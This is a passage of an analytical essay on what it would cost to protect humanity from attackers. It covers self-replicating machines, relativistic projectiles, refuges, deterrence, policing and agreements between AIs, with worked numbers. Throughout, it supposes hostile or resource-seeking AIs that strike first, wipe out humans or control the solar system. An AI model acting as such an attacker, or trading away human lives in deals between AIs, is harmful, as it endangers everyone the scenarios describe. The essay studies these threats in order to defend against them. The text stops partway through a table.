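An attacker therefore has to choose between speed and secrecy. Machines that multiply quickly give off heat that satellites can detect. Multiplying slowly enough to stay cool gives defenders months or years to find and destroy them. Replicators that copied themselves every 100 seconds would reach the heat limit for 19°C of warming within about two hours, after consuming only 0.001 percent of all living matter. Within that limit, the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

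But Freitas's times are probably too long. He assumes that the last doubling releases 5 × 10²³ joules, but estimates elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³. If machines got their energy from what they ate, and used it at the rate that warms Earth by 4°C, they would use all of it up in about four months instead of 20, which would still give useful warning.

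The right-hand column is more worrying. It assumes machines that waste less energy than any design Freitas knew of, but a civilization near the limits of technology might have them. They could finish the last doubling in 14 hours with only 4°C of warming. Faster replication would still produce more heat, but defenders would have hours instead of months.

Machines that ran on sunlight would add hardly any heat. Freitas considers a "gray dust" that floats in the air and builds itself mostly from carbon dioxide. Starting from a single machine, it could dim the Sun by one percent in less than two days and block it completely three and a half hours later. If monitors could recognize the dust at a hundred-millionth of its final density, that would extend the warning to about 14 hours. Once the sky was dark, the dust would multiply much more slowly because the machines would have to share the light.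 Freitas proposes dropping 88,000 tonnes of defensive machines with fine nets, which could sweep the whole atmosphere in a day. People could survive a few days of darkness, so the sweep would not have to finish before the Sun was blocked.

The gray dust would weigh about 370 million tonnes by then, over 4,000 times as much as the machines sent to collect it. But the attacker would have built only the first speck, while the defender would need all 88,000 tonnes of collecting machines ready in advance. The cost-exchange ratio can therefore be very unfavorable to the defender even when destroying each machine is much easier than building it.

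### Hunting people instead of forests

Freitas's thermal argument applies much better to forests than to people, because an attacker could kill every human without eating the biosphere. Freitas estimates that human bodies make up only about a ten-thousandth of the mass of living things. He also considers machines that multiply quietly and attack only once there are enough of them, and calculates that about 40 grams inside a body could kill a person in one second. Building that much for each of eight billion people would release about as much heat as humanity's energy use does in half an hour. Spread over a month, the heat would average 13 gigawatts, the output of a dozen or so large power stations. Satellites looking for unusual heat would probably miss it if the machines were scattered around the world.

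His solution is to put about 100 billion microscopic monitors inside each person. Their combined volume would be less than half a cubic centimeter, and they could examine every cell once a day. They would detect a milligram of hostile machines within about a millisecond, and he calculates that a dose that small would take about 60 years to kill. Monitoring all plants and animals in a similar way, with each cell checked about once a year, would use around 10 gigawatts.

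Freitas thinks the defenders have the advantage while hostile machines are still multiplying. The defenders can prepare large numbers of machines in advance, their machines don't have to copy themselves or hide, and breaking a complex machine is easier than making one. Once the attack begins, only the first of these advantages remains in full. He therefore recommended infrared satellites, research on defenses and an immediate moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later technical survey, repeats his conclusion that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort.

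*Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply, objected that Freitas could be right in every detail and there might still be no safe path to the technology. It argued that the same manufacturing methods would first produce aircraft and nuclear weapons in enormous numbers, and that the tactics in a real arms race would be more devious than the ones he considered. Snyder-Beattie is more optimistic about barriers, even against tiny machines. A machine small enough to float through the air can carry little energy for burrowing through a wall, and a strong dose of energy or chemicals should destroy it as it does a germ. But Freitas mentions that machines might join into larger ones, and then a filter would not be enough.

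### What full protection would take

One way to protect everyone would be to seal the places where they live and filter the air. Pushing ten liters of outside air per second through a fine filter takes about 10 watts per person. For eight billion people, that is 80 gigawatts, or about 0.4 percent of humanity's energy use. Freitas's monitors would need about one more watt per person if they used as little power as those he proposes for plants and animals. The combined 11 watts is about a ninth of the 100 watts a human body uses, and the total for everyone is far less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. Building and repairing the equipment would take additional resources, but a civilization that could make such machines could probably spare the materials easily.

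Life in sealed habitats would be much more restricted than life on Earth today. Every visitor, delivery and pet could carry in a pathogen or replicating machine, so someone would have to inspect or quarantine them. People could walk in a forest only if they wore suits or if machines monitored the whole environment. Separate habitats would limit how many people one breach could kill, but only if people moved between them slowly enough for an infection to be noticed before it spread. If a disease showed no signs for ten years, people might hardly ever be able to move between habitats.

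Changing human bodies might allow more freedom. People could have stronger immune systems, or cells different enough from each other's that no single disease could infect everyone. Variety alone would not stop a determined attacker, though. If each new pathogen cost $1 million, defeating a thousand different kinds of body would cost $1 billion. Doctors would also need a thousand kinds of medicine. More radical changes, such as replacing lungs or living as an upload, would remove the vulnerable parts of the body, but some people would not count that as protecting them.

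Monitors inside the body would let people keep their bodies and go outside. They would also put armed machines in every organ, able to destroy any cell they classified as not belonging there. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy objected to Drexler's shields on similar grounds, warning that they might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere. A mistake in software that everyone shared could kill everyone at once. Random mistakes would do little damage. If each person's monitors checked 100 trillion cells a day and wrongly destroyed one in a trillion, that person would lose 100 healthy cells a day, which the body would easily replace.

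The monitors' software would need updates, because an attacker could study a fixed set of monitors and design something they didn't recognize. But anyone who controlled the updates could control the devices inside every human body. Requiring several independent groups to approve each change would make abuse harder but slow the response to a real attack. If people refused the monitors, hostile machines could multiply undetected in their bodies, so others might want to force them to accept monitors or keep them in quarantine. The alternative is to watch the laboratories and factories where an attack might begin, which would intrude on people's work instead of their bodies.

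## Would moving people be cheaper than defending the planet?

Earth is hard to defend because it is fragile, easy to find and unable to dodge. People could instead live in shelters deep underground, in habitats orbiting the Sun, in habitats that keep changing course far from any planet, or as uploads with copies in several places. Housing everyone this way could take far less material than defending Earth against relativistic projectiles, if people accept crowded homes and nobody insists on staying behind.

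### Deep shelters

A kilometer of rock would protect people from a beam that melted the ground above them, and food made by bacteria would keep them alive without sunlight. Most impacts would leave all but the nearby shelters intact. Giving everyone 60 square meters of floor would mean digging out about 500 tonnes of rock per person. For eight billion people, that is 1,400 cubic kilometers, or a cube 11 kilometers on a side.

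Shelters would not stop an infection that someone carried in before the doors closed, or machines that landed and dug. Shelters also can't move, and each must release waste heat, so an attacker could look for warm ground or water. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a paper defending space settlement, agrees that refuges, food stockpiles and DNA banks on Earth could prolong humanity's survival. It argues that many of these would work better in space, because everything on Earth depends on a single biosphere.

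### Habitats in orbit

Anyone living in open space needs a substitute for Earth's air and magnetic field, which block most cosmic radiation. *Shielded Dumbbell L5 Settlement* (Janhunen, 2020) describes a 200-person habitat made of two spheres that circle each other twice a minute, so that residents feel normal gravity. Each square meter of wall contains about nine tonnes of material, mostly asteroid rock, compared with the ten tonnes of air above each square meter of Earth. Radiation inside would stay below 20 millisieverts a year, a common limit for people who work with radiation. The habitat would weigh 446 tonnes per person, and shielding would make up 97 percent of that. *Space Station Rotational Stability* (2024) finds that shielding outweighs the interior structure about tenfold in large stations and 100 to 1,000 times in smaller ones.

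Bigger habitats have less wall per person, so Janhunen's figure drops to 35 tonnes per person in a habitat for a million people. By the same scaling rule, a town of 10,000 would weigh roughly 120 tonnes per person. Housing everyone alive would take 800,000 such towns, which together would weigh about a trillion tonnes, less than a two-millionth of the mass of the asteroid belt. The lasers that might protect Earth from 2,600 relativistic projectiles would weigh around 15,000 times as much as all the towns.

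Habitats don't need much energy either. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) models a settlement of 1,000 people that uses 12 kilowatts per person, or 20 if it makes its own equipment. At 20 kilowatts each, eight billion people would use one part in 2.4 trillion of the Sun's output. But the settlement has to install about 1.8 tonnes of equipment per resident every year to replace what wears out and let the population grow by one percent.

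The trillion tonnes would be enough only for crowded homes. *World ships* (2020), a study of vessels that would carry generations of people to another star, lists a design with suburban conditions that weighs 100 tonnes per person before fuel. Others, with as much room as thinly settled countryside, weigh from 800,000 to almost 9 million tonnes per person. Homes for everyone in that range would weigh from nearly half as much as the lasers to almost five times as much.

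Habitats in ordinary orbits would survive an impact on Earth or a shade that blocked its sunlight, and each could seal itself off during an epidemic, but they would be easy targets for a beam. Vaporizing rock takes roughly 10 megajoules per kilogram, so an attacker with a millionth of the Sun's output could vaporize all 800,000 towns in about 25 seconds if it could re-aim its lasers quickly enough. The habitats would also be easy to find. The solar panels and radiators of even a 200-person habitat would make it about as visible as an asteroid 150 meters wide, the kind NEO Surveyor is meant to find.

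### Habitats that keep moving

Millidge's advice to move some people onto unpredictable courses works much better far from the attacker. Suppose a habitat 10,000 AU (a sixth of a light-year) from the Sun changes its speed by 11 meters per second in a random direction every four months. By the time a beam fired from near the Sun arrived, the attacker's information about the habitat's position would be nearly four months old, and the habitat could be anywhere in a circle 110,000 kilometers in radius. A millionth of the Sun's output, spread over that circle, would be about seven times as strong as sunlight at Earth, which a mirrored hull could withstand. At ten times the distance, the attacker would have to cover 10,000 times the area, even if the habitat used its engines no more each year.

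With engines like today's ion thrusters, these changes would take about 140 kilograms of propellant a year and two kilowatts of power for each person. Sunlight is 100 million times weaker there than at Earth, so the habitat would also need a few grams of fusion fuel per person each year. Getting there takes much more energy than dodging. At one percent of light speed, the trip would last 16 years, and habitats for eight billion people would have as much kinetic energy as the Sun gives off in 11 seconds. A message to Earth would take two months.

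A projectile that steers can follow a habitat that changes course, a self-replicating machine can search for it, and a single informer could reveal its position. Wiblin sees little danger from distant civilizations in the next 1,000 years and thinks humanity could almost certainly have backups on random orbits around the Sun by then. If he is right, hiding from aliens is not urgent. But a rival AI in the solar system could become dangerous much sooner, and a random orbit close to the Sun would offer little protection from it.

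### Uploads with backups

Uploads take the least material. Nobody knows how much data a human mind requires. If each mind took a petabyte (a million gigabytes), and storage were as compact as the best DNA storage researchers have achieved, one copy of all eight billion people would weigh about 40 tonnes, roughly a truckload. Uploads also don't need food or air, and germs can't infect them.

Extra copies of a person lower the risk of death but raise the risk of capture. An attacker that can't destroy every copy may still be able to steal one, then hold it hostage or make it suffer for as long as the machine running it lasts. If each storage site has an independent 1 percent chance of a theft, someone with copies at 100 sites has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one. Encryption would help if the keys were kept somewhere else.

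| Refuge | What it defeats | What gets through | Material per person | Power per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep shelter | Loss of sunlight, beams that burn the surface, most impacts | Infections carried in, machines that dig | 500 tonnes of rock dug out | About 0.5 kW, with food from bacteria |
| Town in an ordinary orbit | Any single impact, a darkened Earth | Beams, large numbers of projectiles | 120 tonnes | 12–20 kW |
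| Town that keeps changing course far away | Distant beams, projectiles that can't steer | Machines that search, informers | 120 tonnes, plus 0.14 tonnes of propellant a year | 14–22 kW |
| Stored uploads | Disease, hunger, the loss of any one site | Flaws in shared software, theft | A few milligrams | Almost none until someone runs them |

### How small can a refuge be?

Small refuges are easier to hide, but an isolated group has to be large enough to last, and *World ships* reviews estimates of that size. The anthropologist John Moore suggested that 80 to 150 people could avoid inbreeding on a voyage of several centuries, but in his simulations small closed groups all died out eventually because their ages and sexes became unbalanced. The anthropologist Cameron Smith also allowed for genetic change and accidents. He recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people and strongly advised against fewer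 than 10,000. *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri* (2018) calculates a minimum of 98 people under a mating scheme designed to avoid inbreeding.

Members of a smaller group would have less freedom to choose whether and with whom to have children. *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (Milligan, 2024) notes that a settlement might need to limit abortion because reproduction in space is difficult, but that banning it could lead to more people than its equipment can support. By Smith's standard, 200 people could not survive alone for long, but a town of 10,000 might.

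We don't yet know whether people can raise healthy children in space. Turyshev lists pregnancy, child development and later fertility among the unresolved questions, and he declines to estimate when a population could survive without Earth. A mature civilization would presumably have answers that anyone planning to move this century lacks.

### When refuges fail together

If each of N refuges has a probability p of being lost, and the losses are independent, then

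chance of losing all of them = p^N.

If p is 50 percent, 20 refuges bring the chance that all of them fail down to about one in a million. Even if p is 90 percent, 132 refuges are enough. This is the main statistical argument for dispersal, and it depends heavily on the refuges failing independently of one another.

Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that something destroys every refuge at once. It might be a pathogen that spreads without symptoms while the refuges are still exchanging visitors, or a flaw in software that they all run. If c is the probability of such a disaster, then

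chance of losing all of them = c + (1 − c) × p^N.

This risk never falls below 1 percent, however many refuges there are, which is 10,000 times the risk in the example with 20 independent refuges. *Security among the stars*, a forum essay, points out that spreading to other planets protects people from supervolcanoes but not from a rogue AI. Cutting the links between settlements would contain more kinds of disaster, though the essay warns that resilience makes settlements less economically viable.

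A patient pursuer also links the refuges' fates, because it can destroy one and then look for the next. If it takes 1,000 years on average to find any given refuge, the last of a million refuges would fall after about 14,400 years, only 14 times as long as a single refuge would last. The inhabitants could survive the hunt only by building new refuges faster than the pursuer found the old ones.

*Space settlement and the time of perils*, another forum essay, expects a few groups of settlers to cut off all communication so that neither a hostile AI's messages nor a dangerous ideology could reach them. A commenter replied that an AI able to wipe out people on Earth could send machines after the colonies, since a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. The essay's author thought an AI would need strange motives to pursue them. The commenter answered that an AI might want every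 available resource, which would give it a reason to attack a colony on Pluto as well as an isolated tribe on Earth.

Adding refuges can increase the danger. JordanStone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that every independent settlement is another place where someone could start a catastrophe that spreads to all the others, such as runaway self-replicating machines. Suppose that each century, each refuge has a 10 percent chance of being lost and a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying everyone everywhere. With four refuges, the risk to humanity is about 0.05 percent per century. With 1,000, it is nearly 10 percent, about the same as with one. The calculation applies to settlements with their own governments and laboratories, but hardly at all to a vault of stored uploads.

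### New enemies and new weapons

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make humanity less safe. Milligan's review describes four of Deudney's fears: weapons in space would make nuclear war more likely, space infrastructure would push Earth toward an authoritarian world state, someone would turn asteroids into weapons, and a colony on Mars would eventually go to war with Earth. Deudney wants humanity to put off ambitious expansion for at least several centuries. *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* adds his concern that Earth could not stop a distant colony from building a hostile AI.

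A refuge with engines could also be used as a weapon. A town of 10,000 people, weighing 1.2 million tonnes, would release about 57 megatons if it hit Earth at 20 kilometers per second. That is slightly more than the largest nuclear weapon ever tested.

*Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (Torres, 2018) likewise concludes that the chance of human annihilation could rise in a colonized universe. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) gives a longer version of the argument, in which isolated colonies would evolve into different species that found each other hard to understand. The distances would be too great for a common government to keep the peace, and the weapons might be too powerful for deterrence to work.

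The blog post answers that colonies with no shared resources and little contact would have less to fight about. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in a war between stars. It adds that if Torres were right about the weapons, a humanity that stayed on Earth would be an easy target for any aliens who did expand. Al Globus, a supporter of space settlement, complains in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* that Deudney never compares these dangers with the dangers of staying. In his view, once settlements could survive alone, a nuclear war or a large asteroid impact would be a catastrophe instead of the end of humanity. Milligan accepts that there may be a dangerous period but sees no politically workable way to give up space.

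These replies are more convincing about other stars than about the solar system, where a beam can cross from one settlement to another in minutes or hours. Deudney's advice also assumes that humanity can still choose whether anyone settles space. If AI systems already had factories throughout the solar system, people would have powerful neighbors even if they stayed on Earth. The AI systems could also house people in refuges without giving them control of the engines. That would remove much of the danger Deudney describes, but it would also take away much of the residents' independence.

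### Saving humanity, people or the planet

Saving the species would take very few refuges. Eighty towns of 10,000 would hold 800,000 people, or one in 10,000 of the people now alive, and one asteroid about 450 meters wide could supply the material to build them. If each town had a 50 percent chance of surviving, independent of the others, humanity would almost certainly survive.

Dispersal does much less to protect individuals. If eight billion people live in refuges that each have a probability p of being lost, the expected number of deaths is p × 8 billion. With p at 50 percent, the expected number is four billion, whether there are 20 refuges or 20 million. Adding refuges makes extinction less likely, but saving more lives requires lowering p through better hiding, thicker walls or faster movement.

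Moving people would not protect Earth's forests, seas and cities, and many people would refuse to leave them. Those who stayed would need almost the same lasers and sensors as eight billion people, because a defense against projectiles has to cover the whole planet even if it protects only one village. A civilization that moved 99 percent of people would therefore save little on planetary defense unless it left the other 1 percent undefended.

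A guardian trying to save resources would be tempted to move people by force. At a million people a day, evacuating Earth would take 22 years. Because a beam gives no warning, everyone would have to leave before any danger was visible, when they had the least reason to agree. Forced relocation would leave people alive but take away their homes, and their children might never be able to return. Forced uploading could be worse, because by Greenblatt's standard, uploading someone who would still refuse after reflection counts as killing them.

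A backup made with the person's consent is easier to justify. The person could go on living on Earth while a scan stayed in storage, to be run only if they died. It would protect those who regard the copy as themselves. For everyone else, it would preserve a record of who they were, but keeping them alive would still require protecting their bodies.

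## Could deterrence, policing or agreement do the work of physical defense?

People who stay on Earth might be safe without a planetary shield if possible attackers were afraid to strike, could not get a weapon ready, or had agreed not to attack. Countries already rely on a mix of all three to protect themselves from nuclear missiles they can't reliably shoot down. Any of these methods would take far less equipment than using lasers to stop relativistic projectiles, but they all require knowing a great deal about what other powers own, do and want.

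### Would an attacker get away with it?

In 1954 a study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten the United States. The reasoning was that if war was bound to come, an early war would be less destructive than a late one. In *MAD with aliens?* (MAD stands for mutually assured destruction), Korhonen (2013) asks whether aliens might reason the same way about humanity. The Americans held back partly because nobody could promise that a first strike would destroy everything able to hit back, and Korhonen thinks aliens would hold back for the same reason.

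Korhonen's attacker must find every important target, hit it, end the victim's ability to retaliate for good, and avoid provoking anyone else. Its risk is

chance of punishment = 1 − P(finds targets) × P(hits them) × P(ends retaliation) × P(no third party acts).

An attacker who is 95 percent sure of each step still has an 18.5 percent chance of being punished. With 90 percent confidence in each step, the chance is 34 percent, and reducing it to 1 percent would take 99.75 percent confidence. Korhonen estimates from Cold War debates that a human government would be deterred by the prospect of losing between 1 and 10 percent of what it has.

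Distance makes such confidence hard to reach. Even if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the Milky Way, neighbors would be about 200 light-years apart, so an attacker's information about the victim would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived. The victim might have settled other places by then. A few survivors could also rebuild, leaving an attacker that wanted permanent safety with only a short reprieve. Korhonen says 5,000 people growing at one percent a year could become seven billion in a little over 700 years, but it would take about 1,400.

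The formula somewhat overstates the danger to an attacker, because it assumes every failed attack is punished, and survivors might prefer to hide. It also leaves out the risk of not attacking. An attacker facing an 18.5 percent chance of punishment might still strike if it thought its neighbor had a higher chance of destroying it one day.

In the essay *Colder Wars*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that striking first is tempting when attacks can come from every side at once, do overwhelming damage, defeat any defense and give no useful warning. Nuclear weapons nearly met these conditions, and Gwern thinks war in space would meet them better. A planet's telescopes and lasers would probably beat a fleet of warships, but an asteroid could carry its own lasers and would only have to survive until impact.

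Gwern accepts that a victim could keep forces for a second strike. A fleet might wait in deep space, listening for a regular signal from home, and set off for revenge if the signal stopped. But identifying the attacker would be difficult. Satellites can trace a nuclear missile to its launch site, and the fallout from a smuggled bomb helps identify who made it. Tracing an asteroid to the victim's own outer solar system would not show who sent it. An attacker could also steal an asteroid from a second star system and throw it at a third, so that the victim took revenge on the wrong party. Torres adds that the more civilizations there are, the harder it is to tell which one attacked.

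Korhonen and Gwern disagree more about whether an attacker can be identified than about warning or surviving forces. Korhonen thinks a lack of warning hardly matters, because weapons take decades or centuries to travel between stars and a reply can wait. He thinks deterrence needs only a reasonable chance that the victim or a witness identifies the attacker. Gwern assumes that a clever attacker can make that chance very small.

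Witnesses matter most when a potential attacker doesn't know how many there are. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) models a civilization that has found a neighbor but can't be sure it has found everyone else. In one example, the neighbor is certain to attack in each of two later rounds. If no outsider acts, striking first gives the civilization an expected 2.63 rounds of survival out of three, compared with 1.91 for doing nothing. If the civilization puts the chance that an outsider acts at 44.5 percent or less, striking remains the better choice whatever it believes about how outsiders would behave. Above that limit, the better choice depends on those beliefs. With 200 later rounds instead of two, the limit falls to 3.9 percent.

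Dam's result shows only that the case for striking above those limits needs some assumption about the outsiders, not that striking is a mistake. The case for leaving the neighbor alone needs a similar assumption. Uncertainty about witnesses therefore weakens Gwern's claim that first strikes are nearly guaranteed, but it doesn't establish that peace is safe.

Another response to sudden threats is to hide. Reiss and Feng think this would appeal to civilizations that travel close to the speed of light, because their clocks run slowly, so new rivals would seem to appear very quickly. Such civilizations might instead send out probes to destroy possible rivals in advance. Earth has no good way to hide, but Korhonen points out that looking weak may offer some protection, because a cautious alien would have to consider that an undefended planet might be bait.

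### Who would retaliate for humans?

In a solar system run by AIs, humans would have no forces strong enough to deter an attack, so a guardian AI would have to threaten retaliation on their behalf, as the United States does for allies without nuclear weapons.

A modest threat could be enough to deter an attacker that only wanted resources. An AI that spared Earth would give up perhaps a billionth of what it could eventually own, so it would gain about that much by destroying humanity. If the guardian had a 1 percent chance of identifying the attacker and destroying a ten-thousandth of its wealth in retaliation, the attacker's expected loss would still be a thousand times its gain.

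Carrying out the threat is harder to justify. A guardian willing to devote a billionth of its resources to humans would have little reason to fight a war that would use up a ten-thousandth, especially once the humans were dead, and the attacker could work this out. The guardian might have other reasons to retaliate, such as protecting its reputation or punishing a power that could attack it next. Korhonen expects witnesses to apply this second reason to anyone who exterminates a civilization. But AIs that saw humans as unimportant might not feel threatened by whoever killed them.

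An automatic fleet like Gwern's would make the threat believable, but it could start a war by mistake. A fleet with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each year would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm within 10,000 years.

Deterrence also requires a guardian to threaten something the attacker values. Losing ten cities would be a disaster for a country, but if an AI had a million equally valuable factories scattered through the asteroid belt, the guardian would have to destroy 100,000 of them to take a tenth of its property. No threat works on an attacker that wants humans dead regardless of what it loses. With deterrence, a guardian could need far fewer lasers than it would to stop every projectile, but if deterrence failed even once, retaliation would not bring back the people killed.

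### Stopping the launch

Police who prevented attacks would not have to predict how an attacker would respond to threats. They could also work where the attacker's equipment was, instead of guarding every direction a weapon might come from.

Launching a one-tonne projectile at 90 percent of light speed (0.9c) within a day takes about 70 times humanity's present power use. At Earth's distance from the Sun, solar collectors would have to cover at least a million square kilometers, about the size of Egypt, to gather that much power. If the collectors weighed 10 grams per square meter, melting all of them would take less than a ten-thousandth of the projectile's energy. More importantly, one patrol near the launcher could replace the 600 million lasers per projectile that a defense around Earth might need.

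Police could also interrupt a launch. At 1,000 times the acceleration of Earth's gravity, a projectile takes 17.5 hours to reach 0.9c. If police cut the power after two hours, it would be moving at 0.23c with 2 percent of the intended energy. It would still carry nearly 600 megatons, but defenders would have 30 times as much warning as they would if they detected a projectile at the same distance moving at 0.9c.

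The best signs to look for depend on the weapon.

| Weapon | What police could watch for | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic projectile | Very large power supplies, energy stores and launchers | Energy saved up slowly, a launcher far from the Sun |
| Diverted asteroid | Rocks that leave their predicted orbits | Rocks that nobody has cataloged |
| Beam | Large laser arrays and the direction they face | A permitted array that suddenly turns toward Earth |
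| Engineered pathogen | Laboratories and the equipment for making genes | A small laboratory in an ordinary building |

Asteroids are the easiest threat to monitor. Changing an asteroid's speed by 41 centimeters per second, enough to turn a near miss into a hit ten years later, would put it up to 1,000 kilometers off course within a month. Present-day telescopes could measure that shift from twice the distance between Earth and the Sun.

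Energy is much harder to police by accounting alone. An attacker who stored power for ten years could launch the one-tonne projectile using less than 300 square kilometers of perfectly efficient collectors. In a large economy, measurement errors could be far larger than the power those collectors supply. If a Dyson swarm collected a millionth of the Sun's output and inspectors could account for 99.9 percent of it, the missing power could launch one of these projectiles every five minutes. Inspectors would therefore also have to look for launchers and energy stores, and visit factories that could build them.

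An attacker must gather materials, build the weapon, store energy and test the equipment without anyone noticing. If each step has an even chance of revealing the plot, and those chances are independent, police have a 94 percent chance of detecting it. They are much less likely to detect preparations for an attack with a weapon that also has a peaceful use. A laser array that sends power between planets can be built openly, and if someone aimed it at Earth, there would be no warning before the beam arrived. Police would have to control where the array could point, perhaps by requiring several rival powers to approve any change of direction.

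Policing is much harder between stars. The nearest planet Torres considers is 10.5 light-years away, so a call for help would take more than a decade to arrive. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that delays of minutes or hours within the solar system are trivial, and that delays of years or decades resemble those in ancient empires. Police stationed beside every launcher would not need to wait for instructions.

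The same paper's stronger objection is that a government able to suppress every danger would also suppress people's freedom to live differently. Police who controlled every launcher could also use one, unless rival powers shared control of them.

### Weapons with no defense

Policing matters most against a weapon that nobody could stop once it was used. The most extreme candidate is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, in which case a small region could in principle drop into a lower one. The change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. No shield or refuge would help, and because the attacker would die too, the threat of retaliation would add no deterrent.

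Physicists don't know whether this can happen. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates from 20 researchers, out of 105 invited. On average, they put the chance that the vacuum is unstable in this way at 45.6 percent and, if it is, the chance that unlimited technology could trigger the decay at 18.8 percent. The individual answers described in the paper imply a higher average for the second figure, at least 25 percent. Multiplying the averages gives roughly a one in ten chance that anyone could ever trigger the decay.

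The 20 people behind that figure disagreed sharply. Eleven thought no technology could trigger decay, and some of them argued that the hot early universe would already have triggered it. Five put the probability at 90 percent or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilization can do anything physics permits. Lukas Finnveden, a commenter on a related essay, disputes that reasoning. Physics can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

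The essay is the warning by JordanStone that each independent settlement adds to the danger of a catastrophe that spreads everywhere. Stone, who also led the survey, argues that if such an event is possible, it becomes almost certain over time. If each of N systems has a probability p of doing so in any century, then over T centuries

chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × T).

With 100 billion systems and a probability of one in a trillion per century for each, the chance is 63 percent after 1,000 years and over 99.99 percent after 10,000. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in the comments that keeping the risk to the whole galaxy at 1 percent per century would require a probability of one in ten trillion per system.

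Stone's calculation treats the risk in each system and century as independent. Another commenter, MichaelStJules, objected that the risks may not be independent, because we don't know what kind of world we live in. If the laws of physics forbid anyone from triggering vacuum decay, every attempt will fail. If there is a one in ten chance that they allow it, the total risk can't exceed one in ten, however long civilization lasts. Stone replied that a civilization would have trouble telling a coin that always lands heads from one that does so 99.9999999 percent of the time. This is a good reason not to be reassured by a long history without disaster, but it doesn't make disaster inevitable.

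Stone thinks preventing such events would take a government that knew every way to cause one, could see anyone trying and had the power to stop them. He compares this government to God and suggests banning interstellar travel until someone solves the problem. Other commenters propose less sweeping measures. Ord suggests that most settlements could lack the means to cause a galactic disaster, for example because their people lived in virtual worlds and could not affect the machines outside. Buck expects AI monitors to travel with settlers and enforce the rules. Jacob Watts imagines a surveillance system that deletes everything irrelevant and can only raise an alarm. Stone worries that help from another star would arrive too late, so the monitors might need the power to intervene.

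Unlike a plague and most other dangers to people on Earth, vacuum decay would also destroy AIs, so even AIs that didn't care about humans would have a reason to prevent it.

### A protected zone around Earth

AIs could also agree to leave Earth alone. If each could get the same resources elsewhere without a fight, even AIs with no interest in humans might accept a protected zone in exchange for a little compensation.

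War usually costs both sides something, so there should be a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose a guardian and a rival both want something worth V. The rival would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the guardian G and the rival R. Both sides then prefer any deal that gives the rival a value between

pV − R and pV + G.

Suppose a guardian AI and its rival dispute something worth 100 to each, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would use up 20 of each side's resources. Both would then prefer any deal that gives the rival between 30 and 70 to war. With Earth the range would be far wider, because the planet is worth so little to an AI compared with the resources a war would use up. If Earth is worth a billionth of each side's resources and war would use up a ten-thousandth, the rival would accept getting nothing, but the guardian would also rather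 hand over the whole planet than fight. An agreement that suits the AIs could therefore be fatal to humans, unless their guardian valued them highly or had made a promise it couldn't break.

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons why states fight even when a deal would be better for both sides. Each state has private information about its strength and determination, which it may exaggerate or conceal to get better terms. States may also be unable to commit to a deal that both want. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both problems, especially the commitment problem, create a serious risk of preemptive war as countries approach advanced AI.

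Commitment could be just as difficult between AIs. Suppose two AIs start with equal industry, and one doubles its industry every year and the other every two years. After ten years the faster one is 32 times as large. It may sincerely promise at the start to respect Earth, but nobody could force it to keep the promise later. The slower one might therefore attack while it still had a chance of winning, and the war could reach Earth.

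Fearon gives less weight to indivisible prizes as a cause of war, since the parties can compensate each other or draw lots. Compensation could work well for Earth, because a party that gave it up could receive matter elsewhere. Jupiter alone has 318 times Earth's mass, though most of it is hydrogen and helium. A lottery would be a reasonable way for two AIs to avoid a war, but it would leave humanity's survival to chance.

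*The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, adds another reason for fighting, the costs of peace. If guarding against a rival costs one unit a year forever, and a war to remove the rival would cost 50 units, war looks cheaper to anyone planning more than 50 years ahead. An expensive physical defense of Earth could therefore give the guardian a reason to attack first. An agreement that allowed both sides to disarm would weaken that reason and avoid the expense of most of the equipment.

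A boundary in space would help enforce such an agreement but would not be enough on its own. Suppose nobody could send anything closer to Earth than a tenth of the distance to the Sun without permission. An asteroid moving at 20 kilometers per second would take almost nine days to cross that zone, so defenders could treat any unannounced object as an attack and still have some time to respond. But a projectile at 0.9c would cross it in under a minute, and a laser could fire from outside it. The agreement would therefore also have to limit launchers and lasers throughout the solar system, with inspectors from several parties at each site.

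Inspectors would also have to find small violations. If a hidden factory started at a millionth the size of everyone else's industry and doubled every six months while the rest doubled every year, it would catch up in 20 years. But inspections thorough enough to find such a factory would also show a rival where to strike, so each side would have a reason to keep some places closed. Korhonen thinks civilizations around different stars might never be able to verify each other's peaceful intentions. But AIs in the same solar system could send inspectors and get an answer within hours or days.

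The AIs might demand something from humans too, such as a promise not to build weapons or new AIs, with inspections to enforce it. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* describes a scenario in which people live on Earth in a kind of preserve among friendly aliens, and counts it as a catastrophe because humanity would never fulfill its potential. Many people might gladly accept those terms if the alternative were extinction, but their descendants would have to live under them too.

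## When does protecting humans stop being cheap?

Once somebody might attack humans, whether keeping them alive stays cheap depends on how much the attackers spend and how much a defender must spend to offset it. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, combines these two amounts.

total cost = s + k × a

Here s is the sustaining cost, a is the share of all resources that attackers spend, and k is the cost-exchange ratio, so k × a is the protection cost. In the table, s is one billionth, which is near the top of the estimates for an Earth that nobody attacks.

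| Case | k | a | Protection cost | Compared with sustaining cost |
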